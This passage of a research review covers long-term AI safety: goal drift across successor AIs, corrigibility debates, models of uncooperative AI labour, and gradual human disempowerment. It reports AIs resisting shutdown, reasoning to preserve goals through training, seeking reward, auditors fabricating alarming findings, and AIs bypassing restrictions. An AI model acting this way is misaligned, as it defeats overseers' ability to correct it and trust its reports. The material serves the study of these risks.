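1. Construct a statement L that means "if T proves L, then P". Logicians have standard methods for making a statement refer to itself in this way.
2. If T proves L, it can also check that proof, so it proves "T proves L". Combining the two, T proves P.
3. T can follow the reasoning in step 2 itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
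4. Together with the starting supposition, this lets T prove "if T proves L, then P". But that is L, so T proves L.
5. By step 2, T proves P.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to AI in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent approves building agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot foresee every action the successor will take, so it has to reason generally that the successor will act only if T proves the action is safe, and that the action will therefore be safe. That last step assumes that whatever T proves about safety is true, which T cannot prove. The AI must therefore reject the successor, even though the successor is exactly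 as careful as the AI itself.

An AI could approve a successor that used a weaker proof system, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. Each version would then be able to prove less than the one before, until no weaker system remained. This approach could still work for a fixed period. If designers began with a sequence of 182,500 systems, each able to prove the next one sound, an AI that rewrote itself once a day would take 500 years to reach the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found ways to avoid the obstacle for some idealised agents. They left open how an AI that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

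An AI that trusts its later versions too much can fail in a different way. In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares describe an agent that puts off an important task forever. Each day it proves that a later version of itself will do the task, concludes that it can safely wait, and does nothing. An AI with this fault might never repair a leak that it intended to repair. Fallenstein and Soares discuss partial solutions meant to give an agent enough trust to rewrite itself safely without letting it delay tasks forever.

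*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes another approach, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted and revises them as it calculates. In the long run, it comes to treat its own future probabilities as reliable. However, the theory does not establish how long this takes, and the procedure is much too slow for practical use.

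The first impossibility result that Yudkowsky asked for in 2006 was that no AI can modify itself while its decision-making stays knowably stable. Löb's theorem is the closest mathematics has come to that result, but it falls well short. The theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, and a successor that nobody can prove safe within T may still be safe. Designers who have good reason to believe T's axioms can conclude that both versions are safe, just as people rely on arithmetic without a proof inside arithmetic that it is reliable. Yudkowsky also asked only for a low total chance of failure, and tests and inspections can provide evidence of that without a proof.

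### When the preserved goals are wrong

The methods that would protect good goals would protect bad ones equally well. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts the argument that digital minds could preserve their values almost perfectly, and regards this as a danger. In North Korea, the group's example, each new leader has differed somewhat in personality, health and competence despite efforts to keep the regime as it was, but a digital dictator would not vary in this way.

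Formation Research proposes several ways to break a bad lock-in. Designers could add random noise to a neural network's internal numbers while it runs, force the AI to restart at regular intervals, or build it to wear out. They could also make it corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or change its goals. Formation Research admits that noise would make the AI less capable overall, and that a built-in restart would fail if the AI could modify its own architecture. Noise meant to free people from a bad AI could also corrupt a good one, and an AI that checked its copies thoroughly would treat the noise as damage and remove it.

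A well-intentioned goal can become dangerous if it never changes. In 1926, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for prohibiting leaded petrol, as long as its use was regulated. Later research showed that lead from exhaust fumes was harming children. An AI with a permanent copy of the 1926 standard would have kept allowing the fuel. To keep people alive for centuries, an AI would have to revise its idea of what is poisonous, and that kind of learning could also change its goals for the worse.

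Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a good institution might be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI's original goals contain a fatal mistake, so that preserving them perfectly would give people an 80% chance of surviving. Suppose also that an approved way of changing the goals would catch nine out of ten such mistakes in time, but would add a 0.01% yearly risk of fatal misuse. The chance of surviving 500 years would then be about 93%. If the yearly risk of misuse were 0.1%, the chance would fall to about 59%, and perfect preservation would be the better choice.

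The AI, or the people overseeing it, would therefore have to distinguish a genuine correction from an attack or a mistake. Error correction cannot make that distinction, because it detects any difference between a new goal and the stored copy, whether the new goal is better or worse.

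## Whether safety survives from one AI to its successors

Keeping one AI's goals unchanged would not be enough if a different AI later took over its work. People may align the first general AI themselves, but AIs will probably do most of the designing and training of its successors. For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers about this prospect and reported that leading AI companies increasingly treat making AI better at programming and AI research as a top priority.

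If each handover from an AI to its successor has a 99% chance of preserving safety, and failures are independent and permanent, the chance that safety survives 100 handovers is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, a 2026 analysis by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, puts the current pace at about one major model release every six months. At that pace, 500 years would bring 1,000 handovers, and the chance would fall to 0.004%. For safety to have a 99% chance of surviving all 1,000, each handover would need a 99.999% chance of preserving it.

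There might be far fewer handovers than this. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) disputes the common assumption that an AI able to improve itself would do so. An AI unsure whether a more capable version would share its goals would have much the same reason to fear that version as people do. But this caution would not stop people from ordering an upgrade, or a less cautious AI from building one.

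The 37% figure also holds only if no AI ever repairs a fault it inherits. Much of the disagreement about successors is over whether they would repair such faults.

### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

Let xₙ be the distance between the nth AI's goals and the intended ones, in one direction or the other. Each handover multiplies this deviation by r and adds a new random error, zₙ:

xₙ₊₁ = rxₙ + zₙ

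If r is below 1, each AI removes part of the error it inherits. If r is exactly 1, it passes the error on unchanged, and if r is above 1, it magnifies the error. Suppose that the first AI has no deviation and that the new errors are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation after n handovers is then

√(1 + r² + r⁴ + … + r²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾)

When r is below 1, this never exceeds 1/√(1 − r²), which is about 2.3 for r = 0.9. When r is 1, it is √n.

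| r | After 10 handovers | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 1.01 | 3.3 | 18 | 148,000 |
| 1.1 | 5.2 | 30,000 | 5 × 10⁴¹ |

After ten handovers, values of r just below and just above 1 give almost the same result. After 1,000 handovers, the typical deviation at r = 1.01 is more than 20,000 times as large as at r = 0.99. Researchers would need to observe roughly 200 handovers to tell these two values apart, or a century's worth at two a year. They would also need a way to measure the deviation directly. A few generations of good behaviour are therefore weak evidence about behaviour over centuries.

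An unusually large error can occur even when r is below 1. Suppose that the errors follow a bell curve and that a deviation of 10 in either direction would be fatal. The chance of a fatal deviation within 1,000 handovers is at most about 1.3% at r = 0.9, and at most about two in a million at r = 0.8. A modest improvement in how well each AI corrects itself can therefore matter more than many extra safeguards of other kinds.

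Landry and Ellen would object that selection pushes goals in a particular direction, so the errors would not average out. If every handover adds a constant push of 0.5, the average deviation at r = 0.9 rises to 5 and stays there. At r = 1, it reaches 500 after 1,000 handovers. For selection to cause unlimited drift, it must either weaken correction until r reaches 1 or push harder over time.

### Why an AI might help to correct itself

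Christiano's argument about corrigible AI, meaning AI that accepts correction, is the best-known case that r could be below 1. It starts from the usual situation, described in a passage that Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes, in which an agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its preferences. If the agent has a distorted version of what its overseers want, its successors will probably inherit the distortion, or drift further if the agent passes on its goals badly.

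A corrigible AI would behave differently, Christiano argues, for these reasons:

1. It wants its successors to share its overseers' preferences, even where its own preferences differ from theirs.
2. It knows those preferences only roughly, but even a rough knowledge is enough to tell it that the overseers would want the remaining errors fixed.
3. It therefore helps to fix them, and it builds successors that are more corrigible than itself.

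Developers would then only have to specify human values closely enough for the process to begin, not exactly. Christiano calls the region of good enough starting points a basin of attraction, because systems inside it move towards the same place. He compares successive AIs to people "walking along the bottom of a ravine" instead of along a balance beam. He adds that they must not jump to a completely different part of the landscape. In the handover model, r might therefore be 0.9 for small deviations and greater than 1 for large ones.

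Max Harms, another alignment researcher, has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only ultimate goal. The AI would aim to give its principal (the person or group it serves) more power to direct and correct it, and would strictly prefer not to manipulate them. Harms expects an almost corrigible AI to help its principal correct it, because it would have no drive to protect itself from change.

Both proposals need a standard outside the chain of AIs. If each AI deferred only to the one before it, it would copy its predecessor's mistakes about what people want, and r would be 1. People could supply the standard as long as they were alive, informed and able to judge, and storing goals exactly could help by preserving what earlier people wanted. But if people came to rely on AIs for nearly everything they knew about AI, their judgement would no longer be an independent check.

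### Why the disposition might not last

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), consider corrigibility unnatural for a system that pursues goals. They argue that an AI powerful enough to be very useful chooses its actions for their results. Almost any result becomes less likely if someone switches the AI off or changes its goals, so accepting correction conflicts with what the AI is trying to do. Yudkowsky's example in *AGI Ruin* is an AI that has to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if it is switched off. Developers could add an exception that makes the AI defer to them, but an AI that examined its own reasoning would have grounds to remove the exception or leave it out of a successor.

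In their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues examined this conflict. They looked for a formula for ranking outcomes that would make an AI shut down when someone pressed a button, without giving it a reason to prevent the press or to cause it. They also wanted the AI to build the same behaviour into any new system it created. One proposal was to make the AI indifferent to whether anyone pressed the button. Such an AI has no reason to stop people from pressing the button, but also no reason to make sure its successors shut down when it is pressed. None of the proposals they examined met all the requirements.

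This argument applies most clearly to an AI that pursues a fixed result in the world. Christiano and Harms reject that starting point. Their AI would aim to serve its overseers' wishes or to preserve its principal's power to correct it, so resisting correction would defeat its own purpose. The dispute is then about whether developers can produce that kind of motive and whether it would survive as the AI learned more.

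*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) restates the pessimistic case around those two questions. As Gillen explains Yudkowsky's original idea, a corrigible AI understands that it may be flawed, so it avoids extreme actions and wants safeguards against its own mistakes. It must keep this understanding even as it becomes confident about other things. Gillen compares it to someone who follows moral rules even when breaking one seems certain to do more good. The more such a person trusts their own judgement, the harder it is to see why they should obey the rule. Gillen thinks an AI could in principle keep its self-doubt, but that building such an AI would be an impressive achievement.

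Gillen mainly argues that developers will run out of visible errors to correct. A shipbuilder who can test only on a lake will soon fix every leak that appears there, but the ship must later survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To prepare for that, the builder needs a theory of how the sea differs from the lake. The comparable test for an AI comes after it has helped to run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. Developers can train away bad behaviour that they notice, but they cannot tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the AI to pass the test. MIRI's 2026 memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* likewise describes modern AIs as "grown" by automated processes, with faults that developers can patch only locally.

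The handover model can illustrate this if the deviation has a visible part, for which r is 0.5, and a hidden part, for which r is 1. If the visible part receives 90% of the variance of each new error, its standard deviation settles at about 1.1. The hidden part's standard deviation grows slowly and reaches 10 after 1,000 handovers, but the record of visible errors would look excellent throughout.

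A commenter asked Gillen why an AI could not report a problem when the problem was only beginning to affect it. Gillen answered that most examples that came to mind happen suddenly, such as realising that one does not endorse a habit. The commenter replied that people often take a long time to change a habit after realising this, and that those who lose their religion usually do so in stages. Gillen accepted the comparison with religion, with humans as the pastor who notices the doubts and tries to redirect them, and granted that this can sometimes work. If AIs changed in stages, developers would have more chances to step in, and less of the deviation would be hidden.

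Gillen concludes that repeated testing and repair is almost guaranteed to fail. Gillen reached this estimate by imagining designs for an AI and counting the flaws that might escape every test, and acknowledges that this method could overstate the risk. Gillen is right that more testing of the same kind cannot find the flaws it always misses, but doesn't show that such flaws would grow from one AI to the next, or that a more capable AI could not supply the missing theory. In Gillen's hopeful scenario, engineers or AI agents recognise that they are not good enough at finding faults, stop, and develop designs they can understand.

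An AI that keeps learning might also change without being replaced by a successor. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that experience could gradually erase an AI's "factory settings" for good behaviour, or that the AI could discard them deliberately. Minai would settle for behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone, which is what people expect of one another and of trained animals. That standard works for individuals because no single person's lapse can kill everyone. Minai also defines general intelligence as the ability to exploit an environment on one's own behalf, which makes it less surprising that an AI with this ability would be hard to keep obedient.

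### EleutherAI's model of AI that builds AI

EleutherAI's analysis models both possibilities with one set of equations. It divides the AI labour used to build future AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Cooperative work tends to make successors easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative work tends to do the opposite. The analysis counts tasks, not whole systems, so an AI that misbehaves on 5% of its tasks contributes both kinds of work.

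The model follows these quantities:

- The uncooperative share of AI labour, which starts at 5%.
- The amount of human labour compared with AI labour, which shrinks as AI labour grows.
- The kinds of misbehaviour that people and cooperative AIs have found, divided into those they have fixed and those they have not.
- The stock of ways to misbehave unseen. This grows because larger and more automated systems are harder to observe, and because uncooperative AIs add to it.

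Cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative successors by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. In the equations, uncooperative work never produces cooperative successors. In the central case, the cooperative and uncooperative pools are equally good at reproducing themselves apart from leakage, and developers' methods initially cover half of all misbehaviour. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of in years.

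A simplified case shows how the parts fit together. Let q be the uncooperative share, L the leakage and f the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have fixed. Suppose that human labour has become negligible and that fixing a fault turns bad work into good work at no cost. The uncooperative share of new work is then

(1 − f)(L(1 − q) + q)

and q moves towards this value. With L at 6%, close to EleutherAI's central estimate, and f at 30%, q settles at about 12%. If f is 50%, q settles at about 6%, and if f is 10%, at about 35%. If developers fix nothing, uncooperative work eventually takes over completely, however small the leakage, because cooperative work keeps leaking and nothing flows back.

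In the full model, f can fall as q rises, because uncooperative work makes misbehaviour harder to find. In the central case, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative. EleutherAI treats 10% as high risk, though it describes this threshold as somewhat arbitrary. There is no single moment when people hand over control, but the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour matches human labour, if AI labour keeps growing at the assumed rate.

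Small changes in the assumptions lead to very different outcomes. According to *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, a companion post, uncooperative work would take over completely if it were only 3 to 4% better at reproducing itself. In the other direction, any one of these changes would keep the share below 10%:

- Leakage is about half the central estimate.
- Uncooperative work is about 30% worse than cooperative work at reproducing itself.
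- Developers put about three times as much effort into monitoring.
- Developers fix known faults about six times as fast.

Even extremely fast fixing reduces the share only to about 8%, because developers cannot fix problems they have not found.

EleutherAI also ran the model many times with different plausible values, and 35% of the runs ended well. Of the runs in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today when AI labour matched human labour, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the others. A good record is therefore encouraging, but each run that ended well had a counterpart that ended badly, though observed misbehaviour in the two never differed by more than two percentage points. EleutherAI recommends keeping old models and testing them again with newer methods, to estimate how much the original tests missed. It has already found that newer tests of the same model reveal more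 misbehaviour, based on the reports Anthropic publishes with its models.

The 25% figure depends heavily on the assumption that all of today's misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself in later AIs. EleutherAI calls this assumption crude. If only a tenth of the misbehaviour did so, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5%. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, EleutherAI's shorter explanation of the model, accepts that uncooperative AIs cannot yet persist without human help and says the most important thing to understand is what would happen if they could.

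The model also holds leakage and policy constant, so it leaves out alignment breakthroughs and government reactions to bad results. These simplifications are reasonable for a few years but not for 500. The model concerns control, and people could survive even if a quarter of AI labour resisted oversight. Its most useful result for long-term safety is that imperfect correction can succeed, but only if people and cooperative AIs keep finding faults as fast as new ones appear.

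### Drift and inheritance in tests

In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues tested whether AI agents keep a goal during a long task. They gave each agent a goal in a simulated stock-trading environment, then exposed it to pressures that favoured a competing goal. In the hardest test, the best agent, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), about the length of a novel. Every model drifted to some degree, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the task. The agents were much less capable than those of late 2026, and the experiment measured how well an AI follows an instruction, not whether its underlying values change.

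In another experiment that year, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a language model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and used them to train a copy of the original model. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. They repeated the experiment with a model they had made misaligned by training it on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the copy still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for control models.

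Cloud and colleagues found that a "student" model trained on a "teacher" model's outputs can pick up the teacher's traits even when the outputs seem unrelated to them, which they call subliminal learning. It generally failed when the two models started with different parameters. They also proved that if the two start with the same parameters, a small enough step of training on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. AIs often produce training data for later AIs, so an unwanted trait could pass to a successor even if a careful inspector found nothing wrong with the data. Good traits could be passed on in the same way. The experiments covered only one transfer, so they don't show whether a trait would fade, persist or grow over a series of successors.

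An AI might also try to influence its own training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports on standard tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, reviewed for the safety organisation Apollo Research. The model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that its answers might become training material and so affect how later versions behaved. For example, it considered that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later. The test environments did not mention training or future models.

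GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that an AI with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them. This matters for Christiano's argument because an AI that tries to preserve its present goals will also preserve any errors in them, whereas a corrigible AI would want people to find those errors. The transcripts show that a model can reason this way without being asked, but they don't show that the reasoning has ever changed a later model.

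### What training selects for

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning developed during reinforcement learning, in which an AI attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A trait can spread this way without anyone intending it. Suppose a trait appears in 10% of an AI's attempts, attempts with it succeed 60% of the time and others 50%, and the trait's share of attempts in each new round of training equals its share of the previous round's successes. The ratio of attempts with the trait to attempts without it then grows by a factor of 1.2 each round. After 12 rounds, the trait appears in about half of all attempts, and after 25 in about 91%.

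Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, offers a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The researchers tested it on several models and training methods. They want to identify which pressures make a misaligned trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause instead of punishing the behaviour. The framework predicts that for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is to work out what will earn a high score and do that, whatever the task.

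*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Training strengthens a trick that helps with one task in 100 only when that task comes up, whereas reasoning about the score can help with all of them. In the toy model, sufficiently varied training can make such reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how strategies that are already common early in training become even more common. If developers establish good habits before reinforcement learning begins, this effect might therefore entrench those habits instead of bad ones.

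Experimental evidence is mixed on whether reinforcement learning makes models seek reward. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI used invented documents to teach versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of reinforcement learning, that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. The programmer vigji (2026) tried the same method in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning apparently does not always produce reward-seeking, which may depend on the model, the tasks or the amount of training.

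There is also evidence that AIs can help with correction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the faults and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the AIs had trained. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers who each had up to eight hours. One would expect this result from Christiano's argument, but Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can already measure, whereas Gillen is concerned with faults that no test reveals.

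AIs trained to find faults in other models can develop faults themselves. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training AI auditors to investigate other models. When each investigation was rewarded separately, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Basing rewards on comparisons between pairs of investigations worked better, especially when some of the audited models had nothing to find. A small model trained this way scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for a much larger one. Rosu and Wang could correct the auditors because they had planted the hidden behaviours and knew the right answers, which nobody would know for a real successor.

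In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capability is a good reason to expect little harm from these models, but not from their successors, because developers build each new generation to be more capable.

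## Losing control through competition and dependence

Even if developers solve every problem with AIs' goals and successors, so that each AI does what its owner wants, people might still lose control because the owners compete. A company that lets AIs make its decisions can act faster and more cheaply than one that waits for human managers, so its rivals must copy it or lose their customers. Armies are under the same pressure, and falling behind has worse consequences for them. Each decision to hand over more work may be sensible for whoever makes it, but together these decisions could leave people without the jobs, positions of authority and skills they would need to reverse the process.

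### What it means to lose control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out that people who warn about losing control rarely define it. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals, whose outcome is not already certain, and to achieve them reliably. This is broader than control over a machine. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook. Similarly, people able to switch off every AI might not be able to feed themselves afterwards. On this account, anyone in control needs:

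- the ability to set goals and change them later
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
- subordinates and subsystems whose goals fit the main goal well enough

Competition could weaken all of these. If AIs supply the figures, draft the options and carry out the decisions, a minister who still signs the laws does little of the sensing, deciding or intervening. Chin and colleagues add that control always belongs to someone and exists at a particular level. For instance, an automated economy might leave only its shareholders in control. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AIs disrupt the systems people rely on. Humanity could lose much of its control over politics and business and still survive, provided it kept its food, water and air.

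### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them by voting, buying and owning things. These systems also need people to function, which gives them an incentive to keep people alive and fairly content. General AI would remove that need.

Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make what people want because workers spend those wages. If AIs do the work more cheaply, people earn less and their spending matters less to companies.

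A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so a government that ruins its citizens also weakens itself. A government that taxes AI companies and defends itself with machines would lose much less by ruining them. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since many of their governments are not very accountable to their citizens. Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, is an exception.

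An idea that kills or impoverishes its followers tends to lose the people who would pass it on. If AIs produce most of what people read and watch, harmful ideas can spread without that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in the others. For example, rich AI companies could lobby for laws that favour automation, and a culture that admired AI could make such laws popular. A government could tax the companies and support people who had lost their jobs, but only while it still answered to those people. The process could begin before AIs work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AIs. If those teams outperform people working without AI but produce results that fit human values less well, important work will gradually come to reflect those values less.

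In the last step of the argument, Kulveit and colleagues say that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction", because it would be global and permanent and people need substantial resources to live well. The claim is modest and leaves open why anyone would take the last of those resources.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a more exact condition. Mutual benefit protects people only while the AI's dependence on them, plus its losses from a conflict, exceeds the share of resources that people need. Suppose that people need 10% of the world's output, and that the AIs would lose 15% of it without human help and another 3% in a conflict. The AIs would lose 18% by refusing to share, so people could insist on their 10%. If better robots reduced the AIs' dependence to 2%, the AIs would lose only 5% by refusing, and people could no longer insist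 on their share.

The paper's biological example is a microbe called *Monocercomonoides*, which lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do their essential work. But the paper also describes an exception: if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything people have, people lose nothing when bargaining fails. An AI that cared about people would also not want to use its advantage. Losing leverage is therefore dangerous only if the AIs, or the people who own them, want what others need to live.

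### Owners, voters and honest advisers

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people would stop earning wages, but argues that some would still own the companies, land and machines. Aligned AIs could invest for these owners, and governments could tax AI income at more than 50%. Owners could also pay for the culture they preferred. A few people would likely become very powerful, rather than everyone losing power.

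The essay also argues that the leaders of a few countries and AI companies probably wouldn't compete until they lost control. If alignment worked, they could have truthful superintelligent advisers to warn them and help them negotiate. The process would also be gradual, giving people time to study it and respond. By the essay's estimate, scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

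Kulveit replied in the discussion that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Another reply added that someone who can still work can recover from a theft, but a pensioner who loses the pension may starve. Kulveit also argued that people can lose real power while keeping formal power. Britain's tax authority descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the 13th century. It still bears the king's name, but he has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. Similarly, a government's AIs might serve the state as an institution while its human leaders merely approved the AIs' decisions.

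A commenter answered that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne to a rival. On this reading, the history is more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one. The example shows that rulers can see a threat coming and still lose. But those who defeated the kings had aims of their own, whereas the argument about competition was meant to apply even if every AI obeyed its owner. If institutions' AIs can overrule the people in charge, somebody has already given them goals that those people would not endorse.

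A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that corrigible AI would solve the problem, since people could correct each AI as soon as it began to take away their influence. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* disputes this, describing ways people could permanently lose power even if they can shut down powerful AIs and have superhuman advisers that do not scheme against them. Competition could lead to this by giving owners a good reason not to use a working off-switch, since a company that switched off its AIs while its rivals kept theirs would go out of business.

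*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the strongest case for the danger. In its scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, customers prefer AIs that flatter them, and developers stop offering truthful ones. People who see the problem become a shrinking minority because they are reluctant to use the AIs that bring wealth. The essay describes this as coherent but calls it harder to believe that people would keep competing if doing so was about to kill them. That is a strong objection to the claim that this route alone would lead to extinction, but it is weaker if the harm stays hidden until it is too late to reverse.

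### The state of vulnerability

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) examine a more sudden kind of failure in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, published by Apollo Research. They placed 12 scenarios from earlier work on a graph according to how severe each would be and how hard it would be to stop, using economic damage as a rough measure. They distinguish these degrees of loss of control:

- Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain.
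- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

For now, they recommend giving each AI only the access and permissions its task requires. They expect this restraint to weaken as more capable AIs become more profitable and militarily useful. Society would then enter a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI has, or could obtain, enough ability and access to cause a loss of control if something went wrong. People could create this state by granting the access, or an AI could do so by bypassing its restrictions.

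Misalignment could trigger a loss of control, but so could what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, a fault unrelated to the AI's goals. For example, when asked about one very rare string of characters, some early GPT models explained the word "distribute" instead. Stix and colleagues argue that pure malfunctions would remain possible even if researchers solved alignment, and that nobody could prove in advance that they would never be serious. An AI's abilities, access and surroundings also keep changing, and each change could make a harmless fault dangerous. They conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice", and that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control.

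How long a society could live like this depends on the odds, which they do not estimate. Suppose there are 100 high-stakes deployments or major changes a year, each with a one in a million chance of causing extinction. The risk over 500 years would be about 5%. To keep it to 1%, each could carry a risk of no more than one in five million.

The conclusion Stix and colleagues reach also covers bounded loss of control, which people would survive and could learn from. It is much more plausible that society will eventually suffer a serious accident than one that kills everybody. They think it may be possible to stay in "perennial suspension", where safeguards keep the danger from materialising. This would take continuous testing, monitoring and emergency planning, which competition gives companies a reason to cut.

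### The slow chief executive

*Control Inversion* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, compares people overseeing a fast AI to a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's speed. In one of the executive's eight-hour days, the staff do ten weeks' work. If they make 1,000 decisions a day, that is 50,000 decisions, and an executive who can review 100 sees 0.2% of them. When the executive spends an hour considering a request, the staff wait 50 hours. In the newsletter Import AI's retelling, the company finds ways to work around the executive.

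Aguirre defines meaningful control over an AI as being able to understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not keep these abilities over a superintelligent AI. If its goals differed from theirs, they would be trying to outwit a faster and more capable opponent. Even if it were perfectly aligned, the difference in speed and complexity would make human control impossible or meaningless. Competition would also push developers to delegate more and check less. He concludes that nobody can win the race to build such an AI, because it would take power from its owner instead of adding to it.

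Slowness alone does not remove control. Company boards may meet only a few times a year, yet they can set rules, hire auditors and dismiss managers. But a board relies on auditors who work at the company's speed. People overseeing a fast AI would need other AIs to audit it, so their control would depend on whether those AIs were honest. If the AI were aligned, the executive might have little control and still be perfectly safe. Aguirre allows that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, through formally verified systems whose abilities developers expanded gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require almost completely reversing current priorities. His argument therefore applies to the present course of development, not every possible one.

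### From pressure to inevitability

Even a small competitive advantage can matter a great deal over centuries. Suppose two groups of companies start at the same size. The first keeps people in charge and grows by 1% a year, while the second automates everything and grows by 2%. The first group's share of the economy falls to 27% after 100 years and to 0.7% after 500.

However, the cautious group also grows to about 145 times its original size. Falling behind would destroy it only if the faster-growing group took the resources it needs to survive. Imperfectly enforced rules can also help. If a tax cancelled the advantage of full automation but governments failed to collect it in one year out of ten, the cautious group would still have 38% of the economy after 500 years. Competition is likely to make humans lose influence if nobody opposes it, but opposition can work even if it fails in some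 years.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose jobs and influence are likely to organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Those protests had little lasting effect, but many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better able to organise. American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths because their laws and institutions differ.

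These are good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth and uniform, but weaker reasons to expect lasting safety. Strikes work only while employers need the strikers, and a government with automated police may not fear revolt. Differences between countries could also intensify competition, because a country that protected human control might fall behind one that did not. Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), regards some of the risks from racing as nearly inevitable unless something decisively interrupts the race. That condition matters because an argument that depends on competition fails if competition stops.

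### Ways to stop the race

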